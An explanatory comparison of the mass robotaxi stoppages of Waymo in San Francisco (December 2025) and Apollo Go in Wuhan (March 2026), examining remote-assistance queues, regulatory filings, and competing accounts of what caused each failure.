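# Waymo's December 2025 stoppages in San Francisco and Apollo Go's March 2026 stoppage in Wuhan: a comparison

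## The two services, the two incidents and the evidence about them

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver in the car. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Many robotaxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, stood still while waiting for a response from remote staff. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan, in central China, after what police called a system failure.

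Tech Brew linked the two events within days of the Wuhan stoppage, describing it as the second mass robotaxi failure in a little under four months. Far more is known about the San Francisco stoppages, because Waymo answered a state regulator's questions in a public filing, while by September 2026 Baidu had given no detailed account of what went wrong in Wuhan.

### What a robotaxi does alone and what it asks for

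Both services operate at Level 4, a grade of driving automation that needs no human to take over while the car stays within set areas and conditions. A Waymo car may carry a passenger across San Francisco at midnight in heavy rain with nobody in the driver's seat, but not on roads with widespread snow or ice. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a request to a California regulator, lists widespread snow and ice as outside its permitted conditions.

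Within those limits, the car steers, brakes and monitors the road by itself. It slows as fog thickens and chooses where to stop at the kerb to let a passenger out. It can also cross a junction where the traffic light has no power (a "dark signal"). Drivers must treat such a junction as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then goes in turn.

In some uncertain situations, the car requests help from remote assistance staff outside the car, who answer questions or suggest a path, such as a way around a blocked street. They do not drive the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they respond to requests from cars rather than watching any car continuously, and that the driving software can use or reject their advice. Senator Markey's office, which put questions to seven American operators in February 2026, similarly described the work as giving approvals or clarifications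 in confusing situations.

The most important kind of request for San Francisco is the confirmation request. A Waymo car at a dark signal may send one to ask remote assistance to verify that it can proceed, and it then waits for a reply. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. That is plenty if few cars need help at the same time, but on 20 December a great many needed it at once.

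The cars also depend on exchanging data with the operator's servers and control centre, known as the backend. When a passenger changes the destination on a phone during a ride, the backend sends the new address to the car. Tech Brew noted that robotaxi companies run routing, navigation and remote assistance on shared central systems, so one serious fault there can affect much of a fleet at once.

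When a car cannot continue safely, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over or stopping in its lane. A human driver does much the same when a warning light comes on, pulling over on an ordinary street but perhaps having to stop in the lane on a bridge with no shoulder. California's rules call the state the car should end up in a "minimal risk condition" and define it as "a low-risk operating condition" for use when the driving system fails. This reasoning applies to one car at a time, and a stop that is cautious for a single car can close a road if a hundred cars stop together or if the car is in the fast lane of an expressway.

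### The services before they stopped

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By January 2026, according to Waymo, it was providing more than 450,000 driverless trips a week to paying passengers in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas. *Waymo Hits 2,500 Robotaxis in US, Shaping the Future of Driverless Rides* gives a rounded estimate of 800 to 1,000 cars in San Francisco, out of 2,500 nationwide. Waymo (2026) gave a firmer number in its filing of 30 January 2026, counting 829 cars that had operated for at least some time within the blacked-out area on the day of the outage.

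Apollo Go was comparable in size to Waymo. Baidu launched it in 2021 and started fully driverless rides in China in July 2022. CleanTechnica's *Apollo Go Reaches 20 Million Trips, 190 Million Fully Driverless Kilometers* (2026) gives the service's total as 20 million rides by February 2026, a total Waymo had passed two months earlier. Passengers took 3.4 million of those rides in the last quarter of 2025, and 300,000 in the busiest week.

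Wuhan was Apollo Go's largest fully driverless zone in China, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's later return to the city. The report says the zone covered 3,000 square kilometres and each car completed up to 20 orders a day and made a profit. So, as in San Francisco, people were paying for rides in cars with no driver. Tech Brew reported that more than 1,000 Apollo Go cars worked in the city. A machine-written digest in Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) gives the same figure but dates it to late 2024, so the fleet may have been larger by the night of the failure. In July 2024, several of the service's cars had stalled in Wuhan and held up traffic, and that August a map fault led Apollo Go to suspend operations.

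### The two evenings

The San Francisco incident began on Saturday, 20 December 2025. A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to about 130,000 customers, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Waymo says some signals were dark as early as noon and its cars coped without notable trouble for the first hours. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests began to arrive much faster than usual, replies slowed, and cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., but the streets did not clear straight away, and the city received most of its reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo reopened the next day, except where the power was still out. *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (Nusca, 2025) puts the reopening on Sunday evening.

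Police in Wuhan received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. on Tuesday 31 March 2026. Apollo Go cars had stopped on major roads and elevated expressways, some of them in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. Police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went to the cars. Police gave a system failure as the preliminary cause, said passengers had got out safely and reported no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes passengers stranded for hours. On 1 April Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that the company had stopped taking orders across the city. The cars returned only in August, in a few suburban districts.

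The cars in Wuhan stopped on the evening of 31 March, but many accounts date the stoppage to April because police issued their notice early on Wednesday 1 April and the international news followed from it. Reuters dated its story 1 April, and the citywide suspension also began that day. Sources differ on what happened at 8:57 p.m. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) gives it as the time the cars began to halt, whereas Caixin Global gives it as the time police began receiving reports from the public. If Caixin Global is right, the first car stopped somewhat earlier.

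### Who licenses robotaxis

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether, where and in what conditions driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers as a service. For Waymo's latest expansion, the DMV approved a wider operating area on 21 November 2025, and the CPUC approved passenger service in that area on 14 August 2026, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

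In China, cities run robotaxi services as pilots, overseen by three national ministries, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). In November 2023, MIIT and partner ministries issued a guide that restricts these pilots to limited areas of the cities, FintecDaily reported. After the Wuhan stoppage, the national government halted new permits nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

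### Two unequal records

The Californian record is detailed partly because a judge repeatedly asked Waymo for information. At a California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) hearing on 9 January 2026, administrative law judge Robert Mason asked Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, whether the number of cars that had stopped was confidential. Stoddard said it was, according to the CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026). Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) adds that he cited trade secrets and that some of the audience laughed sceptically. Three weeks later Waymo reversed its position and provided written answers with a timeline and a total of 1,593 stoppage events. The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

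Waymo's filing is the best source for times and totals because only the company holds the logs. But Waymo also has a licence to protect, and it chose which figures to release. It stressed that the disclosure was voluntary and argued in the same filing that the outage raised no safety issue for the CPUC to take up. It did not publish the length or location of each stop.

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's transport agency also wrote on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. It found 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on 20 December, compared with six on the previous Saturday. City staff keep these records to send help, so they include only what somebody reported, and the agency warned that several of its figures were probably far too low. The records are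 still a valuable, if partial, check because they do not come from Waymo. The company knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars by hand, while the city found at least four involving driverless cars.

The Wuhan evidence does not allow a comparison of that kind. The central document is a short police notice. It is good evidence for the date, the places and the absence of injuries, but weak evidence for the cause, because police wrote it within hours and "system failure" does not identify which system failed. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said that the authorities would publish the findings of their investigation. FintecDaily wrote that five months later Apollo Go had still not disclosed what triggered the failure or what it had changed since, and a Chinese news outlet that sent the company questions on 26 August had received no reply.

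Estimates of the size of the Wuhan stoppage come from press reports. The figure of "at least 100" cars comes from one traffic officer, speaking in a video that the Shanghai news outlet The Paper published and Reuters then cited. Other reports give "dozens", or 80 to 100. These numbers are good enough for an order of magnitude. Dozens of later articles repeat the officer's estimate, but they are not independent counts. The Wuhan figures count cars, while Waymo's total counts stops, and one car can stop several times in an evening.

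Passengers and emergency workers describe what the totals leave out, such as how long a call for help went unanswered. Their testimony is strong evidence of what happened to them but poor evidence of how many others had the same experience. What they report about causes also needs care. For example, a customer service agent told one Wuhan passenger that the network had failed, but the agent may not have known whether that was true.

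Regulatory documents such as permits, rulings and letters record what an authority required and when, but they seldom describe events on the road. California publishes many of them. For China, much of this information has to come from press reports, such as San Vicente (2026), *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, which reports the return of robotaxi authorisations in July.

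The evidence is weakest on the cause of the Wuhan stoppage. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), states as fact that the cars stopped because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, but it names no source. An unnamed industry insider told The Paper that the cars had probably hit an unexpected condition and triggered a safety self-check. Both accounts fit what people saw on the road, but neither comes from anyone known to have examined the cars or the servers.

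## Waymo's own account of why its cars stopped

Waymo has explained the San Francisco stoppages in writing twice, first in a blog post three days after the power cut, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and then at greater length in its filing to the CPUC on 30 January 2026. In both, it said that its cars could cross dark signals, but that too many of them requested confirmation from remote assistance at once, and that the resulting backlog caused the stoppages. That explanation is probably right in outline. However, the figures Waymo has published are not enough to reproduce the backlog, and one of its early statements points to an additional cause that it later stopped mentioning.

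### From a dark signal to a blocked junction

A Waymo car usually treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop without help. It occasionally sends a confirmation request and waits for a reply, but on an ordinary day the wait is short. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter of 17 February 2026 that the average wait was "a matter of seconds", including the time a person needs to look at the scene and reply.

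Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, said at the hearing on 9 January that the company had deliberately biased the procedure towards having cars ask a person during the early stages of its service, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's transcript. The likely reason is that a signal that looks dark may have lost power or may be showing a red the car cannot see, and mistaking an unseen red for a power failure could kill someone. Stoddard said the approach had worked in smaller outages. An outage at three junctions, for example, produces only a few requests, which a few people can answer.

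On 20 December, Waymo's cars sent requests faster than they were answered, and traffic built up behind each car waiting for an answer. That traffic included other Waymo cars, which then could not move either.

Dark signals may also have made the cars' requests for help harder to resolve without a person. Waymo told the senator that its cars normally resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before anyone replies. For example, a delivery van blocking a car's lane often drives off while the car waits. But a signal without power stays dark, so a car waiting at one is less likely to resolve its own request. A much larger share of requests than usual may therefore have needed a person that evening, though Waymo has published no figures that would confirm this.

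### The afternoon and evening

According to its filing, Waymo began calling cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m. because some of its own buildings had lost power. This was after the first dark signals at noon but before the surge in requests at about 5 p.m. When Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., it stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them in.

The city's records support Waymo's account of a surge at 5 p.m. better than its statement that the first hours passed without notable trouble. SFMTA reported that firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic. At around 2:30 p.m., someone complained to 311, the city's non-emergency line, about a robotaxi stopped at a junction where the traffic light was out, according to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*. Mary Ellen Carroll,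 head of the city's emergency management department, told city supervisors at a hearing on 2 March that problems with driverless cars began "almost immediately". Still, Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell counted 20 complaints to 311 about Waymo cars impeding traffic between 4:30 p.m. and shortly after 10 p.m., so the worst disruption seems to have come when Waymo says it did.

It is less clear why the surge came at 5 p.m. and not at 3 p.m. About 30% of the city was already without power just before 3 p.m., according to CBS News' *Major outage leaves more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco without power*. At the March hearing, Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said that the outage had lasted into the evening and that its scale and the cars' caution at dark signals had together created the problem. That does not explain the two-hour lag. Traffic may be part of the answer,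 because a four-way stop is much harder to handle when many cars are waiting and impatient drivers edge out of turn. Waymo listed erratic driving by other people among the possible reasons for its cars' stops, but did not connect it with the rise in requests.

Waymo also kept carrying passengers well into the blackout. At 4 p.m. its press office told the San Francisco Chronicle that the cars were still serving the city, according to a Chronicle article republished by Mass Transit, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At the March hearing, which The Voice of San Francisco covered, Waymo said it had kept going partly because the power company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. It also said its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations, so it did not cancel trips at once.

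It is uncertain whether Waymo suspended the service unprompted. In the filing, it presented the suspension as its own response to conditions on the street. But at 5:46 p.m., nine minutes before the suspension, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a car in the way of a fire engine. He later said he had phoned her to ask that the cars leave the roads immediately. The published texts do not show when he called.

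### How the queue grew, and why the published figures do not reproduce it

A small rise in requests can produce a long queue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people answer dark-signal requests and each request takes half a minute, so together they can clear 20 a minute. If 18 requests come in each minute, cars wait only seconds. If requests rise by a third, to 24 a minute, the queue grows by four cars every minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting at junctions, and the next car to send a request will wait six minutes.

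Queues like this are also slow to clear. When requests fall back to 18 a minute, the ten people reduce the backlog by only two cars a minute and need an hour to clear it. This may partly explain why the streets stayed blocked after 5:55 p.m. Suspending the service stopped new bookings, but hundreds of cars may still have had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or a safe place to park. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana wrote to the mayor that every car had pulled over or was on its way back.

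The mechanism is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with Waymo's own numbers. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, or about eight for each of the 829 cars in the affected area. Its filing treats noon to 11 p.m. as the peak of the outage, and 7,000 crossings over those eleven hours come to about 11 a minute. If the cars had sent a confirmation request at every crossing, a team of 70, the number on duty worldwide in February 2026, could have spent more than six minutes on each request without falling behind. That assumption should overstate the load from these crossings, since Waymo says cars ask only occasionally.

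An average over eleven hours understates the peak. The number of customers without power fell from 130,000 to just over 40,000 by 9:30 p.m., KQED reported, so the cars probably met fewer dark signals late in the evening than at 5 p.m. The table recalculates the average as if the same 7,000 crossings had taken place over shorter periods, still assuming one request per crossing.

| Assumption about the 7,000 crossings | Requests per minute | Time 70 staff could spend on each |
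|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m. | 10.6 | 6.6 minutes |
| All between noon and 6 p.m. | 19.4 | 3.6 minutes |
| Half of them between 5 and 6 p.m. | 58.3 | 1.2 minutes |

Even under the deliberately harsh assumptions in the last row, there is more than a minute for a job that normally takes seconds. Something else is therefore needed to explain a backlog. There are several possible causes, none of which Waymo has quantified.

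One is the peak rate of requests. The 7,000 figure counts only successful crossings, so it leaves out cars that sent a request and never got across, and a car may send more than one request at the same junction. Another is how many people on shift that evening could take these requests. If only 15 of the 70 could, the last row of the table would give them about 15 seconds per request, and a backlog would be plausible. Each answer may also have taken longer than usual, because a person looking at a jammed junction in the dark has more to check. Finally, the same staff were also serving Waymo's other cities on the last Saturday before Christmas, and presumably handling requests from San Francisco cars about blocked lanes and obstacles.

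Waymo treats most of this information as confidential. It told Senator Markey that the frequency of requests is a trade secret because competitors could use it to judge the company's engineering progress. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

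### What "70" means

Waymo has 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any one time, out of a larger total staff. It counts among the 70 its Event Response Team, a senior group in the United States that handles collisions, towing and contact with the police. Press coverage of the March hearing left the impression that 70 was the total. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) reported that the company "employs" 70, and The Voice of San Francisco described a cadre of about 70.

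The total workforce must be several times larger. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or nearly 300 people on 40-hour weeks, not counting holidays. Most of them are off duty at any moment and could in principle be called in during a blackout, but this only helps if they can log in before the streets become congested.

The figure is also from February, when Waymo had 3,000 cars, up from about 2,500 in December. If staffing had grown in proportion to the fleet, 58 people would have been on duty on the night of the blackout, which would change the table above only slightly.

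More importantly, the 70 staff are not interchangeable. Waymo certifies them for particular types of request and sends each request only to someone certified to handle it. Requests range from simple checks, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty, to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo has not published how many staff could confirm that a traffic signal was dark.

Waymo sets staffing levels from records of past requests by city and time of day, and from forecasts of trips and mileage. That method should work well for predictable peaks such as a Friday rush hour, but badly for an unexpected event such as a substation fire. Jain told the supervisors that the company has "dynamic systems" for adding remote assistance when demand rises. But on 20 December, answers to requests had slowed by about 5 p.m. and Waymo had to suspend the service almost an hour later, so any extra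 staff came too late or were too few. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, said the company had since improved its ability to add staff in a major incident, but he could not tell the supervisors how many people it had added. Waymo's representatives also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, though the company had published both numbers two weeks earlier.

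Supervisor Bilal Mahmood was more troubled by where the staff work. About half of them are in the Philippines, and he asked how Waymo could justify relying on them to assess an emergency in San Francisco. Jain replied that location had "no implications" for what happened. He seems to be right about delay. A message typically takes 0.25 seconds to travel between a car and the Philippines, compared with 0.15 seconds for the American centres, and that difference does not explain why a car stood at a junction for two minutes or more. Senator Markey's office pointed out that the overseas figure is two-thirds higher. The extra tenth of a second could matter a good deal to someone steering a car remotely, but Waymo's staff do not do that. Mahmood's worry about judgement is a separate matter. The staff abroad hold Philippine driving licences and train on local road rules, and no published evidence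 shows whether they answered more slowly or less well that night.

### Whether the mobile network failed

In the first days after the blackout, some engineers suspected that requests for help and the answers to them were not getting through at all. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, and Lawler, in *Frozen Waymos backed up San Francisco traffic during a widespread power outage*, described wireless data as limited. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, speculated that all wireless communication might have gone down, in which case the cars could not have received help however many people were waiting to give it.

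Waymo gave the theory some support. On Monday 22 December a spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that the scale of the outage "and its impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. The next day Waymo published its blog post, which attributes the delays to the spike in requests and does not mention connectivity. Stoddard did not mention it in his January account to the CPUC, and it is not in the filing. The spokesperson had also said that cars asked for help "in limited instances", which is hard to reconcile with the "concentrated spike" Waymo described the next day. Waymo may have learned more from its logs by then, but it did not explain the change.

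A complete loss of signal is unlikely. Waymo told Senator Markey that a car which loses contact with remote assistance can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. On 20 December many cars stood at junctions instead, as they would if they were waiting for a reply. Waymo also directed cars to park or return to the depot that evening, which it could hardly have done without a working connection to most of them. Over 96% of the 1,593 stoppage events it logged ended with the car driving on by itself, but this is weaker evidence because some of those cars may never have needed an answer.

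A slow or patchy network is much harder to rule out. If pictures from a car arrive late, the person answering its request needs longer, and a team that takes a minute per request instead of half a minute can answer only half as many. In that case, poor reception would have made the backlog worse without being its main cause. Waymo says it logs every interaction between its staff and its cars, so it should be able to tell how much of each delay came from the network and how much from the queue, but it has not published that breakdown.

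### Koopman, Smith and Waymo's replies

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure". According to Mexico Business News, he meant that the company could not handle a surge of cars needing help at once. He thought the cars' software had probably not failed.

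The roles of software and management in the stoppages are hard to separate. Waymo had programmed its cars to send requests about dark signals, and its main repair was to that software. But Koopman's criticism fits the decisions that people made that day. Waymo knew that signals were out and, by 3 p.m., that its own buildings had lost power, yet it kept accepting passengers until nearly 6 p.m. It also appears to have had no automatic alarm for a jump in dark-signal requests, since it listed one among the improvements it made afterwards.

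Waymo conceded a fair amount when it said that it had set up the confirmation procedure during its early deployment and was now refining it to match its current scale. A procedure that works for a few dozen cars can fail with 829, and Waymo could have worked that out before the blackout. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argued that operators should have to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Cummings also wanted the federal government to make sure that companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. Koopman worried mainly about an earthquake, and called the blackout "a shot across the bow".

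Pictures from that Saturday showed some robotaxis blocking others, and Smith suggested that the operator might need to free particular cars first to release the rest. If five Waymo cars are lined up at a dark signal, answering the fifth car's request achieves nothing until the first has moved, but a system that treats every car as a separate case may answer the fifth one first. Smith had also noticed a broader weakness in how the industry sorts, assigns and reassigns requests when there are too many of them. He argued that poor sorting could produce spiralling delays worse than those caused by a staff shortage alone. This would help to explain how a team that seemed large enough fell behind, though Smith was writing from outside the company and did not know how Waymo orders its queue.

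He also questioned the Level 4 label. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote assistance, where a human driver would not pause, is arguably Level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over. For years he has argued that a minimal risk condition should have to meet a minimum standard, so that stopping just anywhere would not qualify.

Waymo's changes since December partly address Smith's point about the fleet. SFCTA reported that Waymo's representatives told the March hearing the company had created a kind of triage system for prioritising operational problems. It is not clear from that description whether the system can identify the one car that is holding up four others.

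William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and thought the cars needed less supervision. He told the Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to go without the extra check. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence for this, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many of them a person had confirmed, which Waymo has not said.

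### What Waymo changed

By 30 January Waymo had added an internal alert that goes off when dark-signal requests surge. On 20 December nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension, and an earlier warning could have shortened that delay. In the invented example above, acting after ten minutes instead of thirty would have left 40 cars waiting instead of 120.

The more important change lets Waymo mark a region as blacked out. A dark signal inside that region is then probably due to the outage, so a car that reaches one has less need to contact remote assistance. Jain said that Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage and that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the filing, Waymo promised only to reduce the number of requests.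 Either way, the change addresses the cause more directly than hiring would, because it reduces requests when every car would otherwise be sending the same one.

Waymo introduced confirmation as a precaution, and inside a marked region the cars will cross more junctions without it. This adds little risk if the cars recognise dark signals as well as Waymo says. The filing gives no error rate for unconfirmed crossings and no estimate of how far requests should fall. The change also doesn't help a car that has stopped for some other reason, such as a blocked lane. The message about the blackout has to reach the cars, so it would be least dependable in the disaster that worries Koopman most, an earthquake that takes down the mobile network along with the power.

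## Police notices and expert inference about the Wuhan failure

In a notice on 1 April 2026, police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause of the Wuhan stoppage and said they were still investigating. By late November, neither the city nor Baidu had published a more specific explanation.

Experts and journalists have tried to infer the rest from what people saw on the road. The evidence suggests a fault in something that many cars shared, probably Baidu's backend or the cars' connection to it, but doesn't show which.

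### What the police and Baidu have said

The police term, 系统故障 ("system failure"), could describe a crashed server, a broken data link or a bug in a car's driving software. English-language reports differed in how confidently they presented it. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) puts the term in quotation marks, while Caixin Global wrote of a "suspected" system failure. On 3 April, Cheng (2026) called it an initial assessment in *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* and noted that Apollo Go had made no formal public response.

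The transport bureau official who promised on 2 April to publish the findings also said the authorities had begun looking for the root cause and were pressing the company to fix its problems. Almost eight months later, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) still described the event only as an abnormal stoppage of many cars. It added that a local department had told residents that Apollo Go was testing on roads in the city's economic development zone before a phased return to commercial service. The authorities presumably asked about the cause before letting the cars back, so they may well know it by now, but they have not made it public.

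Baidu has come close to discussing the failure once. On a call with investors on 18 May, its chief executive, Robin Li, mentioned "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale", according to Baidu's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). If he meant Wuhan, the remark would fit a problem that worsens as a fleet grows, such as an overloaded server. But he did not mention the stoppage, and the phrase is too general to count as evidence. In its third-quarter results in November, Baidu credited Apollo Go with an excellent safety record, as 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报*, and left Wuhan out of its list of the service's progress.

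Apollo Go also rewrote the risk warning in its booking program on 18 August, FintecDaily reported. The new text lists network faults, communication failures, hacking and power cuts as known risks, which passengers accept by ordering a car. A cautious lawyer would probably have listed all four anyway, so the warning is weak evidence of what caused the March stoppage.

The remaining explanation comes from the company's customer service agents, who EVMagz (2026) reported had told local media about "network abnormalities". Customer service also told Jiemian News that operations in Wuhan had resumed, but on 1 April it confirmed to others that the company had suspended service across the whole city. These conflicting answers about whether the service was running make the agents a poor source on why it had failed.

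### Why the cars probably shared a fault

Unrelated breakdowns cannot explain that evening. If each car in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 had a fault once a month that made it stop in the road, about 33 cars would stop each day, or about four in a three-hour evening. At least 100 cars stopped in Wuhan, so something must have affected many of them together.

It is less certain how close together the cars stopped, because nobody has published a list of when each one did. Police dated the first calls to 8:57 p.m., and Phoenix wrote that calls then came in one after another. A driver stuck behind a robotaxi may wait several minutes before calling the police, so the cars could have failed all at once or over half an hour. The timing could help identify the cause, since a cut connection would tend to stop cars at nearly the same time, whereas an overloaded server might stop them a few at a time.

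It would also help to know how many of Apollo Go's other cars in the city kept driving. Some would have been parked or charging, and others may have stopped at the kerb without drawing complaints. But if several hundred carried on as normal, the fault affected only part of the system, such as one group of servers or the cars running one version of the software.

### A lost link between cars and backend

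Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang of Jiemian News that communications between the cars and the backend had probably failed. He thought this was more likely than a failure of the driving software because so many cars had stopped at once. He added that a loss of communications can hinder remote monitoring and intervention.

A car and its backend typically check their connection by exchanging short messages at least every few seconds. If replies stop for longer than a set time, the car's software can treat the link as lost and begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. If one break affected a hundred cars, their timers would start together and all of the cars would stop at about the same time. Apollo Go has not published how long its cars wait or what they do when the time runs out.

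One passenger's experience fits this explanation. Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and about 30 minutes later it played an automated voice message that gave a "network issue" as the cause. If the message was stored in the car and played without outside instruction, it is good evidence that the car's software had detected a lost connection. But if the backend sent the message, the connection was working again while the car was still stopped.

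A general failure of the mobile network is unlikely, though, because passengers used their phones to call the police, and at least one reached an Apollo Go agent through the car's SOS button within about 15 seconds. Any break was probably narrower. For example, the private connection between the mobile carrier and Baidu's servers could have failed, or an expired security certificate could have caused the servers to reject the cars' messages. Ordinary phones would have kept working in either case. The SOS calls may also have taken a different route from the driving data, so one successful call does not show that the rest of the link was working.

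### A fault in the backend

The connection may instead have worked while Baidu's servers failed. A faulty update could have crashed the program that assigns routes, or a database could have been overloaded. The cars' messages would then have reached Baidu, but no usable reply would have come back. Neither the passengers nor the customer service agents could have told this apart from a lost connection.

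Several things went wrong at once, which is consistent with a shared backend failure but doesn't establish one. Lu's app kept showing the trip as active while the car stood still. According to Phoenix's technology desk, another passenger pressed the SOS button repeatedly and the system disconnected each time, and it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service. A hundred stopped cars would overwhelm a call centre that normally handles calls from a few passengers an hour, even if every server were working. The app might also have shown the trip as active because a working server had lost contact with the car and kept displaying the last status it received.

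An earlier problem at Apollo Go, a map fault in August 2024, showed that one error in shared central data could halt the service.

The main difficulty with this explanation is that accounts of that evening describe stopped cars only in Wuhan, although EVMagz reported that Apollo Go was in 26 cities by then. A failure of servers used by every city should have stopped cars elsewhere too. The fault would therefore have had to be in equipment, data or software that served only Wuhan, which is plausible for the service's largest driverless zone. Baidu has not said how it divides its servers between cities. If the cause was a lost link, that too would have had to be local.

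### An onboard self-check

The industry insider who suggested to The Paper that a safety self-check might explain the stoppage called it "a proactive strategy by the system to ensure safety" (EVMagz's translation) and said such cases were not uncommon in the industry.

A self-driving car's software constantly checks that its equipment is working, for instance that the cameras are sending pictures, the brakes respond and the satellite position matches the map. If it finds a serious enough fault, the car stops, because driving on with a failed camera could kill someone.

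The best evidence for this view comes from a passenger who spoke to Red Star News, in an account that FintecDaily repeated. The ride felt jerky from the start. The car then turned a corner and stopped, and the screen showed a message that the driving system was "abnormal" and staff would arrive in about five minutes. A problem inside the car could explain both the jerkiness and the message. But the message may be the standard text for any unplanned stop, and the promise of help was probably automatic, since nobody had come after ten minutes. When the passenger pressed the SOS button, the agent who answered said the network had failed.

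A self-check explains how the cars stopped better than it explains why. A hundred cars would not all fail their tests in one evening by chance, so the failures must have had a common cause. A lost connection could be that cause if the connection is one of the things the car tests, which makes the insider's account compatible with Zhu's. It would be a separate explanation only if the common cause was already inside the cars, such as a software update with a bug that appeared hours after installation. Zhu's argument from the number of cars does not rule that out, because a hundred copies of the same faulty program can fail together.

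Wang reported that Lu's car pulled off the main carriageway after the in-car SOS system responded. Its steering, motor and sensors evidently still worked, and it may have needed only an instruction or a restored connection. A lasting hardware fault in that car is therefore very unlikely. A bug that completely disabled the driving software also seems unlikely, but a false alarm is possible, since a person could have cleared it remotely. TechNode reported that crews towed away malfunctioning cars, so not every car recovered this way.

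Baidu could probably settle the question from its logs. If its servers kept receiving messages from the cars after they stopped, the link was working and something else caused the stoppage. If the messages ended before the cars began to brake, a failed link is the likely cause.

### How "cloud failure" became the usual explanation

In the first days, reporters mostly kept to the police wording or made clear which explanations were guesses. TechNode cited unnamed analysts who suspected either a problem with cloud communication or a flaw in the system's algorithms, two explanations broad enough to cover nearly every possible cause.

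On 9 July, Phoenix blamed a lost cloud connection without the earlier caveats and without naming a source. On 3 August, its technology desk described a "cloud system failure", citing only unnamed reports. FintecDaily's September article used a similar phrase, though the same sentence said Apollo Go had never disclosed what triggered the failure.

None of these articles mentions a document, a log or an official, so their agreement on a cloud fault adds nothing to what Zhu had inferred in April. A cloud fault is still a sensible guess, and there may be a real leak behind one of the articles. The term is also vague, since it could mean a broken link to the cloud or a failure of the cloud itself, which need different repairs. The articles switch between the two meanings without saying so.

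### Stopping in the lane and pulling over

If a car's cameras have failed, changing lanes blindly could be worse than braking gently and switching on the hazard lights, so stopping in the fast lane may be the best minimal risk manoeuvre left. That would comply with a rule that requires only a controlled stop.

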